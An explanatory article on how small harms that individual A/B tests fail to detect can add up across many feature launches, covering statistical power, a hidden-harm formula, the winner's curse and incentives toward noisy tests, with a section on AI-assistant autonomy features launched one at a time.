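# How undetected harm adds up across many A/B-tested feature launches

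## What is an A/B test, and what does "no significant harm" mean?

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly assigns users of a website or app to one of two groups and compares what they do. The treatment group gets a changed version of the product, and the control group keeps the current one. Search engines, streaming services, shops and social networks use A/B tests to decide which changes to launch to all users. The usual rule is to launch a change if it improves what it was meant to improve and the test shows no significant harm elsewhere. This rule is fairly cautious for a single change, but it can let through a lot of harm over hundreds of changes, because most tests are too weak to detect small harms and each test looks at only one change.

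### One feature from idea to launch

*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A team wanted to add extra links under ads, leading straight to particular parts of the advertiser's site, and expected them to make the ads more useful. Bing randomly split its users into two groups, showed one group ads with the links and the other ads without them, and kept each user in the same group from visit to visit.

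The random split makes the comparison fair. Without one, a comparison can mislead. In an example from Kohavi and Longbotham, users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users see more errors and rarely cancel. Random assignment spreads heavy and light users evenly over both groups, apart from chance differences, so any remaining gap between the groups comes from either the change or chance.

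A team also has to decide what to measure. The success metric is what the change is meant to improve, which for Bing was revenue per user. A guardrail metric is one that the change must not worsen. Bing's guardrail metrics measured how much people engaged with the search engine, while other companies track app crashes or calls to customer service. A team typically starts by showing the change to a small percentage of users, to catch serious errors. It then splits users evenly between the two versions, which gives the most precise comparison for a given number of users. The length of the test depends on the product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, gives a typical range of three days to three months.

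Bing's links raised revenue, but they made the engagement measures worse and the pages slower, probably because they took up space. The team compensated by showing fewer ads per search. With this change, the feature brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year, with what Kohavi and Longbotham call "neutral user impact". In reports on A/B tests, "neutral" usually means that a statistical test found no significant difference, which is a weaker claim than saying that users were no worse off.

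### What the test compares

An invented test shows the difference. The guardrail metric is the share of users who make a serious complaint within two weeks, and each group has 100,000 users. 1,000 users complain in the control group and 1,030 in the treatment group. The estimated effect of the change is therefore 30 extra complaints per 100,000 users.

Two groups of this size would differ a little even if both had the same product. The standard error is the typical size of this chance difference. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives it as σ√(2/n), where n is the number of users in each group and σ measures how much the metric varies from user to user. Here it is about 45 complaints per 100,000, so a difference of 30 would not be unusual.

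By convention, a team calls an effect significant only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 87 complaints. When a change has no effect, this threshold limits false positives, which are significant results produced by chance in either direction, to 5% of tests. Many reports instead give a p-value, which expresses the same comparison as the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the change had no effect. Kohavi and colleagues found that some textbooks and software vendors wrongly describe it as the probability that the result is due to chance, which makes a high p-value look like proof that a change is harmless.

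In the invented test, the estimated increase of 30 complaints is below the 87 needed for statistical significance, so the team reports no significant harm and launches the feature if the success metric has improved. The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 57 fewer complaints to 117 more. Because this range includes zero, "no significant harm" means only that the data have not ruled out that the change is harmless. The data also have not ruled out a rise in complaints of nearly 12%.

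In *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019), data scientists at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix ask whether one may conclude that two versions are the same if a test fails to find a difference between them. They observe that most practitioners test for a difference by default, even when they want to know whether the new version is no worse.

### False negatives and power

Now suppose the change really does cause harm, adding 50 complaints per 100,000 users, a rise of 5%. If the company repeated the test many times, the estimates would scatter around 50, and only about one in five would pass the threshold of 87. The other four would be false negatives, which are real effects that the test fails to detect. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, so this test has about 20% power to detect this harm. For a service with 50 million users, the missed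 effect would mean 25,000 more people with a serious complaint every two weeks.

A bathroom scale works in much the same way. Suppose its readings vary by about half a kilo, and someone puts a 200-gram paperback into a suitcase standing on it. The reading might barely move, or even drop. The scale would easily detect a stack of bricks, but it is too imprecise to detect the book reliably, so the reading doesn't show that the book weighs nothing.

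Companies commonly plan for a power of 80%. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. In the invented test, that is 125 extra complaints per 100,000, or one extra complaint for every eight existing ones. A smaller effect has a less than 80% chance of being noticed.

Even the largest companies can struggle to detect small effects, because the number of users a test needs grows with the square of the precision wanted. Kohavi and colleagues give a rule of thumb of n = 16σ²/δ² users per group, where δ is the smallest effect the test should detect. In their example of a website where 3.7% of visitors buy something, detecting a relative change of 10% in that rate requires 41,642 users in each group. By the same formula, a change of 1% requires about 4.2 million, and a change of 0.1% more than 400 million. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), most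 of them at Netflix, also point out in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* that even the largest firms must spread a finite user base over many tests at once.

Power also differs from metric to metric within the same test. Kohavi and Longbotham mention that 100,000 users over two weeks may be enough to detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another. Changes in rare events are the hardest to detect, and many of the things a company most wants to prevent are rare. If 100 users in 100,000 complained instead of 1,000, complaints would have to rise by about 40% for the invented test to have a power of 80%.

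A false negative does more harm on a guardrail metric than on a success metric. *What is a False Negative Rate (Type II Error)?*, a glossary entry from the music service Spotify, explains that a company that misses a real improvement loses an opportunity, whereas one that misses a real deterioration ships it to everyone. Spotify takes some account of this by treating a neutral test as informative only if it had enough power on every relevant metric, according to the company's *Beyond Winning*. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether there was no effect or too little data. This standard is stricter than only looking for significant harm, but even a well-powered test provides little information about harms smaller than the one it was designed to find.

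### Each change alone, the product as a whole

After a launch, the changed product becomes the control for the next test. If the launch caused a small undetected harm, both groups in the next test have it, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The same thing happens with the suitcase if someone adds fifty paperbacks one by one and compares each reading only with the one before. Almost every book will seem to weigh nothing, but the suitcase will end up ten kilos heavier.

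Users experience the total effect of the launched changes, which is the difference between the product with all of them and the product with none. No ordinary A/B test measures this difference. Chou and colleagues write that the cumulative returns of a testing programme are "not measurable in any one experiment", and the same is true of cumulative harms. Sigerson and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined effect of many changes from their survey of industry methods. Measuring the total effect requires either a calculation over many past tests or a separate group of users who receive none of the changes.

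Undetected effects can also be improvements, and some will cancel out, so the total is not necessarily harmful. Still, there is reason to doubt that they balance. Spotify reports that in a mature product the effects of tested changes lean towards the negative, because an improvement needs a good idea executed well, while a bug is enough to make the product worse. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, warns that product quality is "the sum of thousands of decisions, and small regressions compound". His article promotes Spotify's testing software, and its 42% figure is defined inconsistently: he first attributes all of those rollbacks to guardrail metrics, then includes changes that only failed to improve their target. His warning does not depend on that figure, since it follows from the arithmetic.

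How much the problem matters depends on how many changes a company makes. Chou and colleagues write that Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year. Sigerson and colleagues write that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more, and cite published figures of over 25,000 a year for the travel site Booking.com, about 100,000 for Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta.

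Harm accumulates only over launches, which are far fewer than tests. In the two parts of Spotify that run about 80% of its experiments, about 12% of experiments end with a winning change. If that rate held across the more than 10,000 experiments Spotify says it runs each year, the company would launch roughly a thousand winners annually, plus technical changes that it ships on a neutral result. Many tests also involve the same parts of the product. On the home screen of Spotify's mobile app alone, more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments in a year.

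### Autonomy features

Companies can test changes to an AI assistant in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues, whose main concern is recommendation systems, note that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change might be an adjustment to the language model or to its standing instructions. One class of changes deserves separate attention. An autonomy feature is a change that lets an AI assistant do more without asking. Recent examples come mostly from ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant:

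- Fewer confirmations. In June 2026 OpenAI gave companies three settings for when ChatGPT must ask before using connected apps. Under the default, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026), it reads from the apps without asking and requests approval only for actions that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo.
- Longer unattended runs. Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Among its longest sessions, the time it works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to a summary of the company's research, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Anthropic adds that these times fell somewhat after mid-January 2026, perhaps because many new users had joined.
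- Memory. ChatGPT can prepare daily briefings that draw on a user's interests, past chats and connected apps, as reported in Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI ChatGPT launches new scheduled tasks page*.
- Access to messages and money. A plugin listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) for August 20 can read, search and send a user's text messages. A feature called Wallet, in OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), lets an agent pay at an online checkout with a substitute for the user's card number.
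- Background tasks. ChatGPT can carry out tasks on a schedule while the user is away, at most once an hour, as CMOtech reported. On August 25, 2026, the software-tracking site Tech Dev Notes' *Scheduled tasks* (2026) logged an extension: an event in another app can now set off such a task.

The release notes show that these features launched separately, sometimes only days apart. They only list launches, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI A/B tested each feature first.

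Companies add features one at a time for ordinary reasons. A test that adds several features at once cannot show which of them caused a result, so the standard design described by Kohavi and Longbotham compares the existing system with the same system plus one "Feature X". In a large company, different teams build different features and finish at different times. Gradual release also limits the damage if something goes wrong. OpenAI, for example, is introducing Wallet in steps, starting with some of its paying subscribers in the United States. Some features also depend on earlier ones. For example, a product must support background tasks before an outside event can trigger one.

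Autonomy can also grow between launches. Anthropic found that Claude Code's running times increased smoothly across new model releases, and took this as a sign that existing models could already work more independently than people let them. In an A/B test of the next feature, both groups would use an assistant with whatever independence it had gained by then.

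## How much harm can pass undetected across a hundred launches?

The total undetected harm depends on how much harm each feature does and how likely it is to pass its guardrail test anyway. If a feature adds 20 complaints per 100,000 users and has a 90% chance of passing, its expected hidden harm is 18 complaints per 100,000. Adding up these expected harms over all features gives the harm a company should expect to launch without noticing.

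### The formula

In symbols, the expected hidden harm is

H = h₁P₁ + h₂P₂ + … + h_N P_N

where

- N is the number of features that the company will launch unless the guardrail test shows significant harm,
- hᵢ is the true effect of feature i on the guardrail metric, positive if the feature does harm and negative if it helps,
- Pᵢ is the probability that feature i passes the guardrail test, and
- H is the expected change in the guardrail metric after the launches, meaning the average result if the company could repeat the whole series of tests many times.

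Calculating Pᵢ requires a model of how test results scatter. The usual model is a bell curve centred on the true effect, with a width given by the standard error sᵢ. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) uses this model for A/B tests at Netflix, justifying it by the central limit theorem, which implies that averages over many users follow a bell curve even if individual users' behaviour does not.

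Suppose the company blocks a launch when the estimated harm exceeds c standard errors. Then Pᵢ = Φ(c − hᵢ/sᵢ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For a one-sided 5% test, which checks only for harm and flags 5% of harmless features, c is 1.645. Some companies have stricter rules. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes one that also requires every guardrail metric to pass a non-inferiority test, which means the data must show that any harm is smaller than a set margin.

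Chou and colleagues compare launch rules at Netflix using a sum of the same form, which adds up the true effects on the company's main business metric of all the changes a rule would launch. They assume that each change has the same effect regardless of which others the company launches. They consider this reasonable for many modest changes in different parts of a product, but it could fail if, for example, two changes do the same job. The formula for hidden harm requires the same assumption, so it does not cover harms that multiply each other. It also requires the true effects, which test estimates cannot simply replace because the estimates are biased for launched features.

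### A hundred features that each do a little harm

In a hypothetical service, 1.0% of users make a serious complaint each month. The company tests 100 features, each with 100,000 users per group. Every feature improves its success metric but also raises the complaint rate by 0.02 percentage points, or 20 extra complaints per 100,000 users. The guardrail is a one-sided test on the complaint rate at the 5% significance level.

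1. The standard error is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 100,000) = 0.000445, or about 0.045 percentage points.
2. The company blocks a launch if the estimated harm exceeds 1.645 × 0.0445 = 0.073 points.
3. The true harm of 0.02 points is 0.053 points below this threshold, or 1.2 standard errors. Chance adds at least that much in about 12% of tests, so the power is 12%.
4. The other 88% of features pass, which means about 88 launches.
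5. Together, these launches add 88.4 × 0.02 = 1.77 points, and the complaint rate rises from 1.0% to about 2.8%.

Complaints would almost triple, although the company followed its rule every time. With 50 million users, nearly 900,000 more people would have a serious complaint each month. There would be some warning signs, since about 12 of the 100 tests would show significant harm, compared with 5 if all the features were harmless. But the company would drop those 12 features and launch the rest.

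The calculation keeps the standard error fixed, but it would grow with the complaint rate. At a rate of 2.8%, the standard error would be about 0.074 points and the power only 8%. Allowing for this gives about 90 launches instead of 88, and the final rate still rounds to 2.8%.

A harm that averages 0.02 points across all users can be much larger for those who use the feature. If only 2% of users do, that average means one extra complaint for every 100 of them, which doubles their complaint rate. Many features affect only some of the users in a test, and *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) lists this dilution among the main reasons why tests have too little power.

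The same arithmetic applies to other guardrail metrics. In an example from Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?*, a glossary entry for its testing software, 50 launches that each slow an app by 5 milliseconds make it 250 milliseconds slower after a year. The entry also says, without giving figures, that startup time at Spotify can drift measurably over a year even when no single test shows a detectable regression.

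### Why medium-sized harms are the worst case

Larger harms do not always add more to the total, because the tests detect them more often. A feature's expected undetected harm is greatest when its true harm is about 1.5 standard errors, which here is 0.065 points. Such a feature passes 57% of the time, so it adds 0.037 points on average. A hundred of them would add about 3.7 points, the highest expected total for any 100 features at this standard error. Harms of 0.2 points each, ten times as large as those in the example, would pass less than once in 400 tests.

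So the guardrail test sets a ceiling on harm only if the company stops every launch for which the test shows significant harm. Companies don't always do this. InfoQ (2021) reported that Airbnb's guardrail system flagged about 25 experiments a month and that the company stopped about five of them after a review. Some of the other 20 may have been false alarms or had benefits that justified the harm.

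This leniency matters more when the harms are larger. If the company in the example launched four out of five flagged features, the expected rise would go from 1.77 to 1.95 points. The difference is small because the tests flag so few features. If each feature did 0.2 points of harm, the same leniency would take the total from almost nothing to 16 points, though reviewers would presumably be stricter with harms that large.

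### When effects cancel and when they add up

The example makes the strong assumption that every feature does harm. If each feature were instead equally likely to raise or lower the complaint rate by 0.02 points, and the company launched all 100, the effects would mostly cancel. The total would typically be about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 points in either direction, compared with 2.0 points if every feature did harm.

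The square root appears because independent effects rarely all point the same way. Someone who tosses a coin 100 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, will typically end up about ten steps from the start. If the coin always lands on heads, they end up 100 steps away.

The guardrail test also helps, because it stops about 12% of the harmful features but only 2% of the helpful ones. If effects are equally likely to be good or bad, the complaint rate would fall by about 0.1 points on average, give or take 0.2.

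If launches have an average effect of μ with a standard deviation of τ, the total effect of N launches is about Nμ, give or take τ√N. Without a guardrail test, going from 100 launches to 400 would double the typical total from 0.2 to 0.4 points if the effects average out to zero, but quadruple it from 2.0 to 8.0 points if every feature does harm. This difference matters more as development speeds up. Rydberg imagines a team that uses AI tools to launch 40 features a quarter instead of 10. If half of its features make the product worse, the number of harmful launches rises from 5 to 20. By the formula, though, the total harm grows in proportion to the number of launches only if the average effect is harmful.

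Even a slight tendency toward harm matters over many launches. Suppose 55 of every 100 features raise the complaint rate by 0.02 points and the other 45 lower it by the same amount. If the company launched them all, the expected total rise would be 0.2 points after 100 launches, about the same as the typical chance variation. After 1,000 launches, the expected rise would be 2.0 points, while the typical chance variation would be only about 0.6.

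With the guardrail test, the average rise from 1,000 such features would be about 0.9 points instead of 2.0. If fewer than about 53 in 100 features were harmful, the test would more than offset this tendency towards harm, and the expected total would be an improvement. Accumulated harm is therefore a concern mainly if features tend towards harm by more than the tests correct.

### Why features might lean towards harm

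Companies choose features that improve success metrics, but these features often worsen guardrail metrics. Bing's extra ad links, for example, raised revenue but slowed the pages and reduced engagement. Rydberg describes a common pattern at Spotify in which a team gets users to spend more time on one part of the app, but those users spend less time on another and are less satisfied overall.

A moderate trade-off of this kind can make launched features harmful on average, even if the guardrail effects of all the ideas a company tests average zero. As an invented example, suppose a feature's true harm has a correlation of 0.3 with its true effect on the success metric, and the features that succeed are on average one standard deviation better on that metric than the typical idea. Their harm is then 0.3 standard deviations above average. If harms have a standard deviation of 0.02 points, this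 is 0.006 points per feature, or 0.6 points for 100 features. The guardrail test would reduce the total to about 0.4 points, which is still twice the typical total from chance alone.

In *Beyond Winning*, Spotify points out that system updates, rewritten code and new infrastructure often carry "only downside risk", such as slower loading or more crashes. Companies make these changes to keep the product running, so they launch them if they seem harmless. Because the changes bring users few improvements, there is little to offset any harm that the tests miss.

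In a passage reposted by Curated SQL, Ritesh Maheshwari explains that improvements to website speed at LinkedIn tend to be large because engineers work on them deliberately. Slowdowns can be any size and come from many sources, including new code and infrastructure changes. A/B tests and other checks can catch the large ones, but small ones "tend to leak to production", so pages tend to get slower over time. LinkedIn responded by having a central performance team look for and fix these slowdowns. So even if individual changes tend to harm a metric, the product doesn't have to keep getting worse, provided that somebody measures the metric and works to restore it.

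### What companies have published

Knowing the average true effect of launched features on guardrail metrics would settle the question. Most published figures cover success metrics, or all tested changes whether or not they launched.

The best evidence for cancellation comes from success metrics. Sudijono and colleagues report that effects in A/B tests are typically centred around zero and vary widely, and show this for three groups of tests at Netflix. They also consider an average at or below zero realistic for many mature products, where teams have already made the easy improvements. But a company launches only the changes that do well on the success metric, which raises the average effect on that metric among launched features. A guardrail test that rarely detects small harms doesn't raise the average effect on the guardrail metric by a comparable amount, and if the two metrics trade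 off, choosing features for success lowers it.

Statsig's *Cumulative impact versus big wins* reports that, across experiments on the vendor's platform, significant negative results are about as common as significant positive ones. Depending on the company, 6–15% of metrics show significant results. The similar frequency of positive and negative results is weak evidence that positive and negative effects balance, because the data mixes success metrics with guardrail metrics and counts only effects large enough to be significant, while accumulation depends mostly on smaller ones.

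Spotify's figures suggest that regressions are common. Spotify reports that about 64% of experiments give a clear answer in the two parts of the company that test most. This includes the 12% of experiments that find a winner, while the other 52% either detect a regression or find no effect despite having enough power. Rydberg's disputed figure of 42% of experiments rolled back is consistent with these numbers, but they don't confirm it. Spotify also claims that results skew negative, but it illustrates this with a schematic drawing of the distribution instead of measured data. Even if detected regressions are common, they are mainly in features that the company did not launch.

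Better measurements exist for processor use. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta looks for regressions, which are changes to code or settings that increase processor use on its servers. One platform has about 800 regressions a year, and the median regression increases processor use by only 0.048%. Eight hundred increases of that size would add up to about 38%. About a tenth of the regressions increase processor use by just 0.005% to 0.01% each, yet together these would have wasted around 4,000 servers if Meta had not found them.

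Meta's figures show that many tiny harms can add up to a large one in a real system. They leave out changes that made the servers more efficient, so they do not give the net effect of all changes. The changes they cover are also mostly engineering work, not features that a team selected for a success metric. Together with LinkedIn's experience, the figures make it plausible that features lean toward harm on speed and computing costs. The evidence is mostly indirect for serious complaints, which may depend more on what a feature does than on how efficiently it runs. The rise to 2.8% therefore illustrates what the launch rule allows, and a company could not use it as a forecast without knowing the average harm of its own features.

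### What the result depends on

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time and keeps the standard error at its starting value for the given test size.

| Assumption | Chance that a harmful feature passes | Expected change in the complaint rate, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 features add 0.02 points each | 88% | +1.8 |
| Half of the features are harmless | 88% | +0.9 |
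| Each test has four times as many users | 77% | +1.5 |
| 20 features add 0.10 points each, the rest are harmless | 27% | +0.5 |
| 10 features add 0.20 points each, the rest are harmless | 0.2% | less than +0.01 |
| Half of the features add 0.02 points, half remove 0.02 | 88% | −0.1 |

If half of the features are harmless, the hidden harm also halves, and the complaint rate ends up at 1.9%. How the harm is spread matters even more, because guardrail tests work well against a few very harmful features but poorly against many slightly harmful ones. In the rows with 20 and 10 harmful features, the features would do the same 2.0 points of harm in total if they all launched, but the tests detect most or nearly all of it.

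Running each test on four times as many users only halves the standard error, which raises the power from 12% to 23%. About 77 features still launch, and the complaint rate reaches 2.5%. To detect a harm of 0.02 points with 80% power, the company would need about 3.1 million users in each group, roughly 30 times as many as in the example. Even then, one in five features would pass, adding a total of 0.4 points to the complaint rate.

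Some effects are so small that no test could have enough users to detect them. Larsen and colleagues calculate that a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would need 9.2 billion users in each group, more than the world's population, to detect a 0.02% change in revenue in a one-week test. They also advise against simply running tests longer to gain users.

Meta can detect much smaller effects on its servers because it can repeat a measurement many times on nearly identical machines. Wang and colleagues explain that Meta's testing system replays recorded requests on the old and new versions of a program and can detect slowdowns as small as 0.01%. A company can't rerun the same month with the same users, so it can do far less to reduce the noise in a complaint rate.

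## Why do launched features look better in their tests than they are?

The formula for hidden harm depends on the true effect of each feature, but a company has only the estimates from its tests. For the features it launches, these estimates are too favourable on average. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises when a company uses the same noisy data to choose a feature and to estimate its effect. It exaggerates the benefits of launched features on success metrics and hides their harm on guardrail metrics.

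### How a launch threshold selects lucky estimates

A test estimate is the true effect plus a chance error. The errors average out to zero over all tests, but among launched features they are positive on average, because a feature is more likely to pass the launch threshold when chance raises its estimate.

Suppose an online shop tests 100 features, each of which would raise sales by 0.5%. Each test has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and the shop launches a feature if its estimate is at least 0.98%, which is 1.96 standard errors above zero. About 17 features pass, and because all 100 are equally good, those 17 pass by luck. Their estimates average 1.25%, two and a half times the true effect. If the shop adds up these estimates, its launches seem to have raised sales by 21%, when the real gain is 8.4%.

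Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, a paper from Amazon, gives a formula for this bias. If estimates follow a bell curve around the true effect, the average error of a launched feature is

bias = s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (k − θ)/s

where

- θ is the true effect and s the standard error,
- k is the launch threshold, so z is the distance from the true effect up to the threshold in standard errors,
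- φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and
- 1 − Φ(z) is the probability that the feature passes.

For the shop, z is (0.98 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.96, and the bias is 0.5 × 0.252/0.169, or about 0.75 percentage points. This is the difference between the average estimate of 1.25% and the true effect of 0.5%. The bias is always positive, and the bias of a total of the estimates is the sum of the biases of the launched features.

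Kessler also shows that the bias shrinks as power rises, and approaches zero when a test is almost certain to detect the effect. This happens because a feature with a large true effect can pass without a lucky result. The table applies the formula to the shop's threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of passing | Average estimate after passing, relative to the truth | 95% confidence intervals that contain the truth |
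|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 7% | 4.8 times | 65% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 85% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times | 95% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.13 times | 97% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.01 times | 97% |

The last column shows a second problem, which is that only 85% of the launched features' confidence intervals contain the true effect. In 2.5% of all tests, the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, so the whole interval lies above the true effect. All of these tests pass the threshold, and since only 17% of the shop's tests pass, they make up about 15% of its launches. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove that the usual interval contains the truth too rarely whenever power is below 50%. Kessler argues that the same is true of an interval for the total effect of many launches.

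When a test has very low power, a significant result can even be in the wrong direction. Spotify's *Lesson 11*, part of an online course on testing, gives an example of a test with an 8.3% chance of correctly detecting an improvement and a 0.56% chance of showing a significant deterioration instead. About one in 16 significant results would therefore have the wrong sign. If the change were harmful, the same error would make it look like an improvement.

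A team can't tell from a single result how much of the measured gain is luck. As Spotify explains, a reported gain of 3% could be an inflated estimate of a true 0.6% or a slight underestimate of a true 4%. To measure the bias, the team needs a second estimate that wasn't used to choose which features to launch.

### A check on a thousand real tests

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, obtained such second estimates without running new tests. They took 1,026 experiments by one product team and randomly split each experiment's users into two halves. Each half gave a separate estimate of the same change's effect on a measure of user engagement.

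The researchers selected the 168 experiments whose p-value in half A was below 0.1. If none of the changes had any effect, we would expect about 103 to pass by chance. Half B was not used in the selection, so the selection did not bias its estimates. If the estimates from half A had also been unbiased, the two halves would have agreed on average.

When half A showed an improvement or a deterioration, half B typically showed a smaller one, so significant harms also looked worse than they were. The gap between the halves was wider in experiments with fewer than 20 million users, and it almost disappeared for the largest effects.

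In a separate test on more than 1,000 experiments, Deng and colleagues checked how often the 95% confidence interval from one half of each experiment's data was consistent with the other half. Across all the experiments they held back for this check, it was consistent about 93–94% of the time. Among those with a p-value below 0.05, it was consistent only about 81% of the time, for both user engagement and page loading time.

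Each half has only half the users, so its estimates are noisier and the bias is larger than in the full experiments. The full experiments would still be biased in the same direction, and the same bias is likely in most mature products. Deng and colleagues write that, in their experience, 70–80% of changes to a mature product have no real chance of moving a metric like revenue, and another 10% move it only very weakly. Many of the apparent winners therefore have small true effects and large estimation errors.

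### The same bias hides harm

Kessler considers a single metric that a company wants to improve, but his formula also applies in reverse, to harm. A feature passes a guardrail test if its estimated harm is low enough, so features whose harm the test happened to underestimate are more likely to launch than those whose harm it overestimated.

For a feature with true harm h, standard error s and a limit of c standard errors, the average estimated harm after passing is

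h − s × φ(c − h/s) / Φ(c − h/s)

The figures below are calculated from this formula, not taken from published results. In the running example, 100 features each add 0.02 percentage points to the complaint rate. The standard error is 0.0445 points and c is 1.645, so the tests of launched features underestimate the harm by an average of 0.0445 × 0.195/0.884, or about 0.010 points. This is about half the harm that each feature really does.

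| Features | Number | Average estimated harm, in points | Sum of estimates | True sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Launched | 88 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 1.77 |
| Dropped | 12 | 0.095 | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| All | 100 | 0.020 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All 100 features are equally harmful, and the estimates from their tests add up to the right total. But more than half of the estimated harm belongs to the 12 features that the company dropped, which look almost five times as harmful as they are. If the company adds up the estimates for the features it launched, it will conclude that complaints have risen from 1.0% to 1.9%, when they have risen to 2.8%. It may also wrongly believe that its guardrail has removed the worst features.

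With smaller harms, the sum of the estimated harms can be even more misleading. If each feature added only 0.006 points to the complaint rate, about 93 would launch, and their estimated harms would add up to roughly zero even though the rate would have risen by almost 0.6 points. If all the features were harmless, the 95 or so that launched would seem to have lowered the complaint rate by nearly half a point.

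The same would happen if someone weighed each book on the unreliable bathroom scale and packed only those that seemed light enough. The readings for the packed books would add up to less than their true weight, even if the scale is right on average.

Choosing features by their success metric can add a further bias to their guardrail results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper from Meta, note that companies often select launches on several metrics but then estimate the effect on only one of them. Success and guardrail metrics come from the same users, so their chance errors can be related. If the treatment group happens to contain more satisfied customers, who buy more and complain less, the feature's sales will look too high and its complaints too low.

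Even a weak correlation between the errors in the success and harm estimates can matter. If the correlation is −0.2 and luck raises the success estimates of launched features by an average of 1.5 standard errors, their harm estimates will be too low by an average of 0.3 standard errors. In the running example, this is 0.013 points, more than the bias from the guardrail test. If active users both buy more and complain more, the correlation is positive and harm is overestimated instead. A company can estimate this correlation from its own user data.

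### Why more tests do not remove the bias

The winner's curse persists across many launches because the test errors of launched features tend to make them look better than they are. Averaging over many tests usually makes a result more reliable by letting chance errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that tend to go in the same direction. The bias of the total grows in proportion to the number of launches, while the usual margin of error grows only with the square root of that number.

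In the running example, the estimates sum to 0.90 points with a margin of about 0.82, so the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.72, just below the true total of 1.77. If the company tested 400 such features, the interval would run from about 2.0 to 5.2 points and the true total would be 7.1, so more data of this kind would make the company more confident in a wrong answer.

This also happens with real tests. At Amazon, the summed benefits of the features launched in 2023 had a margin of error of only 3%, but Kessler's corrected total was nearly 60% lower. At Netflix, Chou and colleagues found that the simple sum over 123 tests was too high and could mislead the company about its launch rules, because one rule looked far better than another by that sum but about equally good by a corrected estimate.

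On a success metric, larger tests reduce the bias because they reduce chance errors and make it easier for good features to pass without luck. On a guardrail metric, a harmful feature passes a larger test only if chance makes its harm look much smaller than it is. With the 3.1 million users per group needed for 80% power, the 20 harmful features that still passed would have an average estimated harm of about 0.009 points, slightly further from the truth than before. But so few would pass that the sum of the estimates would be only about 0.2 points too low, compared with 0.9 points in the original example.

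A company could also rerun each successful test with new users and estimate the effect from the second result alone. This estimate would be unbiased as long as the company reported it regardless of what it showed. Mudd and colleagues consider this too expensive to do on a large scale. They also warn against testing one change several times and using only the runs that pass, because that would bring the bias back.

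### Why teams may prefer noisy tests

The discussion so far has assumed that each test's size is fixed. But teams choose how many tests to run and how large to make them, and the way a company rewards launches can influence these choices. In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) argues that low power can result from such incentives as well as from a lack of users or good tools.

His model has two parties. A product team decides how many features to test and how ambitious they are. The owner of the page or service where the features appear decides how to score the results and which features may launch. The team's resources are limited, so running more tests makes each estimate noisier, and pursuing more ambitious ideas leaves less for testing. The owner wants the launched features to have large true effects, but nobody can observe true effects, so the team's reward is the sum of its launched features'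 scores.

If a team is scored on its raw estimates, it gets credit for lucky errors. Suppose none of a team's ideas have any effect, and it can run either 25 tests with 400,000 users per group or 100 tests with 100,000. By chance, 2.5% of the tests will show a significant improvement under either plan, so the second plan produces four times as many apparent winners. Its tests also have twice the standard error, so each winner looks twice as good. The team can therefore expect eight times as much credit from the second plan.

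In Kessler's model, a team that maximises a reward based on raw test estimates runs too many imprecise tests of overly cautious ideas. The owner would gain from at least a small shift towards fewer, more precise tests of more ambitious ideas. As the cost of running a test falls towards zero, the team's best plan approaches running as many tests as possible, with almost no ambition or precision. Kessler suggests that automation and AI could push companies in this direction by making tests cheaper.

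The model does not cover undetected harm on guardrail metrics, which is also more common in smaller tests. A team that prefers many small tests will therefore get more false winners and miss more harm.

Kessler proposes that owners score each feature by its posterior mean, which is the best estimate of its true effect given both the test result and the results of earlier tests. This is a form of shrinkage:

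score = μ + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (estimate − μ)

where μ is the average true effect of the features a team tests, τ is the standard deviation of those true effects, and s is the standard error of the test. Suppose μ is zero and a test shows a gain of 1%. If the standard error equals τ, the feature scores 0.5%. If the standard error is twice as large, it scores only 0.2%. The invented team with useless ideas would score nothing, because its true effects do not vary and τ is zero.

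If μ and τ are correct, this rule removes the reward for noise. The team's and the owner's interests then match exactly, unless each launch also has a downside that only the owner bears. If it does, the team will still want to launch too many features. Kessler includes such a downside in the model, to account for maintenance and unwanted interactions between features.

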